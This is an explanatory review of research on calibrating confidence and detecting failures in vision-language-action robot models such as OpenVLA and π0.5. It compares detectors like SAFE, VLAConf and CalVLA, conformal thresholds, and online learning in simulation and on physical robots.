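Some vision-language-action models (VLAs) produce probabilities. The open model OpenVLA describes each movement with seven numbers, such as the rotation of the wrist and the opening of the gripper, and assigns a probability to each possible value of each number. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) compared the average probability of the seven chosen values with how often the robot succeeded. The tests used LIBERO, a simulator of household tasks, with 500 attempts for each set of ten tasks.

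The average is a plausible clue because a model tends to give its movements higher probabilities in familiar scenes. But it can be low even when the robot is likely to succeed. If half the demonstrators picked up a mug by the handle and half by the rim, the model may split its probability between two movements that would both work. The average can also stay high after success has become impossible, such as when the robot has knocked a bottle out of reach. Zollo and Zemel found that calibration improved until about halfway through an attempt, then levelled off or got worse.

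Averaging OpenVLA's probabilities over 20 rewordings of the instruction reduced its calibration error by up to about 40%. But many newer vision-language-action models produce continuous movements and have no such probabilities to average.

### A detector that reads internal signals

Gu and colleagues looked inside the model instead. They plotted the numbers that VLAs compute just before producing a movement, and found that failing attempts at different tasks ended up in the same region of the plot. They used this to build a failure detector called SAFE:

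1. Run the VLA on several tasks and label each attempt a success or a failure.
2. Record the internal signals at every step.
3. Train a small network to give low scores throughout the successful attempts and high scores throughout the failed ones. It needs only the final label, not the moment when things went wrong.
4. Use successful attempts to choose a threshold, and raise an alarm whenever a later attempt's score exceeds it.

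In simulation, the simpler of SAFE's two versions separated failures from successes with an average AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on new ones. On new tasks with OpenVLA, SAFE scored 0.73, while summaries of the model's own action probabilities scored 0.50 to 0.54, no better or barely better than guessing.

SAFE's score isn't a probability, so it has no calibration curve. Robotics researchers often use "calibration" to mean step 4, where the aim is a chosen rate of false alarms.

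### How a conformal threshold works

SAFE sets its threshold with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set the width of a range. Robotics researchers were already using this method in 2023, when Allen Ren and colleagues built KnowNo, in which a robot's language-model planner asks a person for help if an instruction is ambiguous.

In a simplified version, an engineer records the peak score in each of 19 successful attempts and sets the threshold at the second-highest peak. If the next successful attempt is like the others, its peak is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks first or second, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20, or 10%. SAFE's threshold varies during an attempt, but the reasoning is similar.

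The method assumes that the attempts are exchangeable, meaning that the new one could swap places with any of the 19 without changing the probabilities. If dimmer lights raise the scores of successful attempts, the guarantee no longer applies, and more than 10% of those attempts will set off alarms.

Even without such a change, the guarantee covers only successful attempts. A detector that assigned random scores could meet the 10% target while missing 90% of failures. The 10% is also an average over all the sets of attempts an engineer might have used to set the threshold, so any one threshold can produce a higher rate of false alarms. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, 2026) tested conformal thresholds in 14 simulated runs. On familiar tasks, false alarms stayed within the target in only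 57 to 71% of the runs.

A failure alarm is more likely to be correct when the robot fails often. Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures and gives false alarms on 10% of successes. If half of all attempts fail, 89% of its alarms are correct, but if only 5% fail, 30% are correct.

### Fitting a probability of success

In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) turn a VLA's internal signals into a probability of success. They first measure how closely the current situation resembles successful demonstrations. To do this, they assign each recorded step a random string of +1s and −1s and train a network to predict the string from the internal signals.

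The network can memorise the string for a situation that occurs only once. When a situation occurs many times with a different string each time, the best prediction is the average of those strings, which is close to zero. For a situation that occurs n times, the squared size of the prediction is proportional to 1/n on average, so a small output means the situation is familiar. The network also uses the number of steps so far, since an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the lift.

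Huang and colleagues then average this measure over the attempt so far and convert the average into a probability. The conversion is a form of recalibration that fits two numbers to labelled successes and failures. The table compares this method with two simpler ones in simulation, using π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence.

| | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
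| Always state the past success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Linear predictor using internal signals | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

The constant forecast had the best calibration and no discrimination, like forecaster A. VLAConf had the largest calibration error of the three but the best Brier score, because it was much better at distinguishing failures from successes.

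Some of that advantage may come from timing. Failed attempts in LIBERO usually run until the time limit, so they reach their halfway point later than successful ones. If Huang and colleagues defined "halfway" by each attempt's eventual length, the step count alone would reveal some failures. On another VLA, removing the step count raised the Brier score from 0.107 to 0.166.

The probabilities could still be useful for deciding when to help. In one set of simulated tasks, the robot succeeded in 88.7% of attempts without help. Brief help from an expert model in the least promising 10% of attempts raised this to 94.7%, while helping a random 9% raised it only to 89.7%. But Huang and colleagues chose which attempts to help using complete recordings of the unaided attempts, which a working robot wouldn't have.

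### Training the model's own probabilities

Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, trained OpenVLA itself, so that its action probabilities would be higher in successful attempts than in failed ones. The method pairs a step from a success with a step from a failure at the same task, after about the same fraction of each attempt's total time. If c₁ is the average action probability at the successful step and c₂ the average at the failed one, then

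penalty = [max(0, 0.2 − (c₁ − c₂))]²

The penalty disappears once the gap between the averages reaches 0.2. Averages of 0.60 and 0.55 are only 0.05 apart, which is 0.15 short, so the penalty is 0.15², or 0.0225. Unlike the Brier penalty in RLCR, it doesn't reward a probability for matching the real chance of success, so it can improve discrimination without improving calibration. Godwin didn't test calibration.

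Retraining the whole model raised AUROC from 0.45 to 0.73 on 100 simulated attempts that Godwin had kept out of training. A small linear detector attached to the original OpenVLA reached 0.64, and the sample was too small to show that retraining was better.

The retrained models also succeeded slightly less often, in 55 of 100 attempts on average instead of 58. That difference could be due to chance. But a failed attempt can contain good movements, and training that makes those movements less likely may lead the model to choose worse ones. CoCal and separate detectors avoid this risk because they leave the original model unchanged.

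### Changed conditions in simulation

Small changes can make a robot fail much more often. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which a VLA called SmolVLA failed in 26% of attempts at one set of tasks under normal conditions. The failure rate was 47% with the camera moved by 3 cm and turned by 3 degrees, 40% in dimmer, warmer light, and 62% in that same light with recoloured objects.

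Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut OpenVLA's successes from 57 in 100 to 17. They trained a linear detector on attempts with the rectangle. In the failed attempts, it separated the steps just before the failure from earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.97. Without retraining, the detector's AUROC on images from a shaking camera was 0.69.

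Even the 0.97 is inflated, because the training and test attempts used the same tasks and starting positions. Mahato and Ren also tried changing the colours, but none of those 100 attempts failed, so there were no failures to detect. This is puzzling, since 43 attempts with unaltered images failed.

Their detector would also have been a nuisance in use, giving an average of 3.3 separate warnings per attempt with unaltered images, even though warnings were active only 2.6% of the time. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since many attempts fail even with unaltered images. Mahato and Ren had set the threshold so that 5% of steps would exceed it, and an attempt can last hundreds of steps. SAFE's threshold avoids this problem by limiting the share of successful attempts that have any alarm.

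New tasks are especially hard if the alarm has to come before the failure. Podolinsky and colleagues used an AI model to mark when each failure began in recordings. They trained their own detector, VLA-TuG, only on what came before that moment, so it would learn the signs of a coming failure rather than what a failed attempt looks like. The table gives the average percentage of failures that each detector caught in time, as the false-alarm rate varied from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would catch at most 20%.

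| What was new in the test | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tasks | 64.6 | 40.4 | 67.9 | 40.2 |
| Combinations of skill, object and place | 64.7 | 41.2 | 67.0 | 47.0 |
| Whole skills, such as stacking | 62.5 | 30.1 | 67.8 | 39.0 |

SAFE's own tests had shown only a small drop on new tasks. A likely reason for the difference is that those tests counted a detection as correct even if it came after the failure had begun.

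Conformal thresholds also did badly on new tasks, keeping false alarms within the target in at most 21% of Podolinsky and colleagues' runs. The researchers' alternative sets a threshold only if it can meet two targets with 90% confidence, one for false alarms and one for failures caught in time. It found no such threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs. In the remaining runs, it met the false-alarm target every time on familiar tasks and 40 to 86% of the time on new ones. Some of that improvement may come from leaving out the hardest runs.

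Engineers can also prepare a detector for changed conditions. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) had the robot repeat tasks with extra objects in view or a reworded instruction, and added those attempts to the data used to train SAFE's network and set its threshold. They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. In simulations with changed conditions, F1 averaged over nine threshold settings rose from 0.71 to 0.75 for one VLA and from 0.86 to 0.87 for another. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't restore the conformal guarantee and that the detector may still fail under changes they didn't include.

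When Huang and colleagues tested VLAConf under changed conditions, they refitted its conversion to probabilities using outcomes from each altered set of tasks. On one set, where OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, succeeded half the time, VLAConf had an expected calibration error of 0.03 and a Brier score of 0.045, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%. The results show that VLAConf could still distinguish successes from failures, but not that its original probabilities would have remained calibrated.

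### Results on physical robots

Physical attempts take time and can damage equipment. Zollo and Zemel considered it too expensive to collect enough of them to study calibration error properly, so there is little evidence from real robots.

Gu and colleagues tested SAFE on a robot arm with 13 tasks, collecting 30 successes and 30 failures for each. The simpler version separated failures from successes better than any of the alternatives they tried. Podolinsky and colleagues tested SAFE and VLA-TuG on eight physical tasks, leaving out one at a time. By the same measure as in the table, SAFE caught 44.5% of failures in time on familiar tasks and 25.1% on the new one, while VLA-TuG caught 47.6% and 25.8%. Neither was much better than random alarms on a new task.

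VLAConf's physical test covered 151 attempts at three tasks. For each task, the last column of the table gives the Brier score of a forecaster who always stated the task's success rate, calculated from the number of successes.

| Task | Successes | VLAConf's calibration error | VLAConf's Brier score | Constant forecast's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
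| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.053 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.158 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the probabilities remain informative on physical robots, but VLAConf scored slightly worse than the constant forecast on every task. The comparison slightly favors the constant forecast, which uses exact success rates that nobody knew in advance. Still, the scores provide no evidence that VLAConf's probabilities distinguished good attempts from bad ones within a task, which an operator would need.

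SAFECAST's physical results have a similar weakness. With one VLA, SAFE had an average F1 of 0.41 and SAFECAST 0.54, but an alarm on every attempt would have scored 0.73, because more than half the attempts failed. With another VLA, SAFE scored 0.75, SAFECAST 0.81 and constant alarms 0.77. The SAFE and SAFECAST scores are averages over nine thresholds, including some that no one would choose, so a single well-chosen threshold might do better.

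*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a more encouraging result on a stove task. The best detector caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the robot, with one false alarm in 8 successes. With so few attempts, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 95%, and the false-alarm rate could be over 50%.

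### Learning after deployment

All these detectors stop learning before the robot starts work. Jadhav and colleagues tested a detector that keeps learning from the outcome of every attempt, without being told when conditions change. Its score is a weighted sum of signals from a small network. After each attempt, the method recalculates only the weights to fit the outcomes so far. It also pulls them towards their original values, so a few unusual outcomes can't change them much.

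The threshold is adjusted using a version of adaptive conformal inference. With a target of 10% false alarms, it rises by 0.045 after a successful attempt that set off an alarm, falls by 0.005 after a successful attempt that didn't, and stays the same after a failure. When Jadhav and colleagues let it move after every attempt, correct alarms also raised it, and the share of failures caught fell from 94% to 29%.

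They tested the method on recordings of 434 attempts by physical robot arms running four VLAs. Partway through each sequence, the task or the version of the VLA changed without notice. The table gives the average AUROC for telling failures from successes at the same task.

| | Fixed detector | Learning detector |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Attempts 1–10 after the change | 0.53 | 0.53 |
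| Attempts 21–30 after the change | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Before the change, the learning detector did worse than the fixed one because a few outcomes from a task it had already learned added more noise than information. After the change, the fixed detector did about as well as guessing. The learning detector did no better at first but improved once it had about 20 outcomes.

A detector that started again from scratch when the task changed had an average AUROC of 0.61 over all later attempts, compared with 0.66 for one that kept learning continuously. Some of what was learned on the old task evidently transferred to the new one, though the detector needed new outcomes to benefit from it.

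Jadhav and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms on the physical robots because they had only five attempts for setting each threshold, and a 10% target needs at least nine successes. In simulation, the false alarm rate was 8 to 9% overall, but 19 to 37% when the light and the objects changed together. The learning detector discriminated better than the fixed one in four of five simulated test sets, by 0.02 to 0.05.

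Other systems learn from deployment in rounds. According to Jadhav and colleagues, Physical Intelligence retrains the success estimate of another of its models, π*0.6, on new outcomes between rounds, and the Sirius project retrains its failure predictors on data from times when people stepped in.

### How a robot finds out that it failed

A simulator has the position of every object, so it can report whether the bowl is on the plate. A physical robot has only its cameras and other sensors, and its motors can make every planned movement and still leave the bowl on the floor. A person had labelled every outcome in the recordings that Jadhav and colleagues used.

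A second AI model could monitor the robot instead. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel, which detects failures as they happen rather than predicting them. It measures whether the robot's planned movements change erratically from moment to moment, and it uses a model that can interpret images to judge whether the robot is making progress. The second check is necessary because a robot can move smoothly and consistently while doing the wrong thing.

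Any such judge will make mistakes, and a detector that learns from its labels will learn from those mistakes too. When Jadhav and colleagues reversed a fifth of the outcomes at random, AUROC fell by 0.036 on the physical recordings. Removing half the outcomes lowered it by 0.060, about half of what the detector had gained by learning. Delaying each outcome by five attempts lowered it by 0.021. A judge that consistently labeled one kind of failure as success could do more harm than random errors, because the detector would learn to treat that failure as normal.

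People also interrupt failures before they finish, which protects the equipment but leaves little of the failure to learn from. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* found that about two-thirds of the recording of a failed simulated attempt came after the failure began. On the physical robot, that share was only 9 to 14%, or about two seconds, because the operator stepped in.

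The detector's alarms can hide outcomes in the same way, because if an alarm stops the robot, nobody finds out whether the attempt would have succeeded. In Jadhav and colleagues' method, the threshold rises only after an attempt sets off an alarm and still succeeds. If every alarm ended the attempt, this could never happen, so the threshold could only fall and the robot would stop more and more often.

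In simulation, Jadhav and colleagues let a random half of the attempts with alarms continue, and AUROC fell by no more than 0.02. They tested the effect of the missing outcomes only on the detector's weights, not on its threshold. Their solution also means knowingly letting some attempts fail, which an operator might accept when the robot is handling a towel but not a wine glass.
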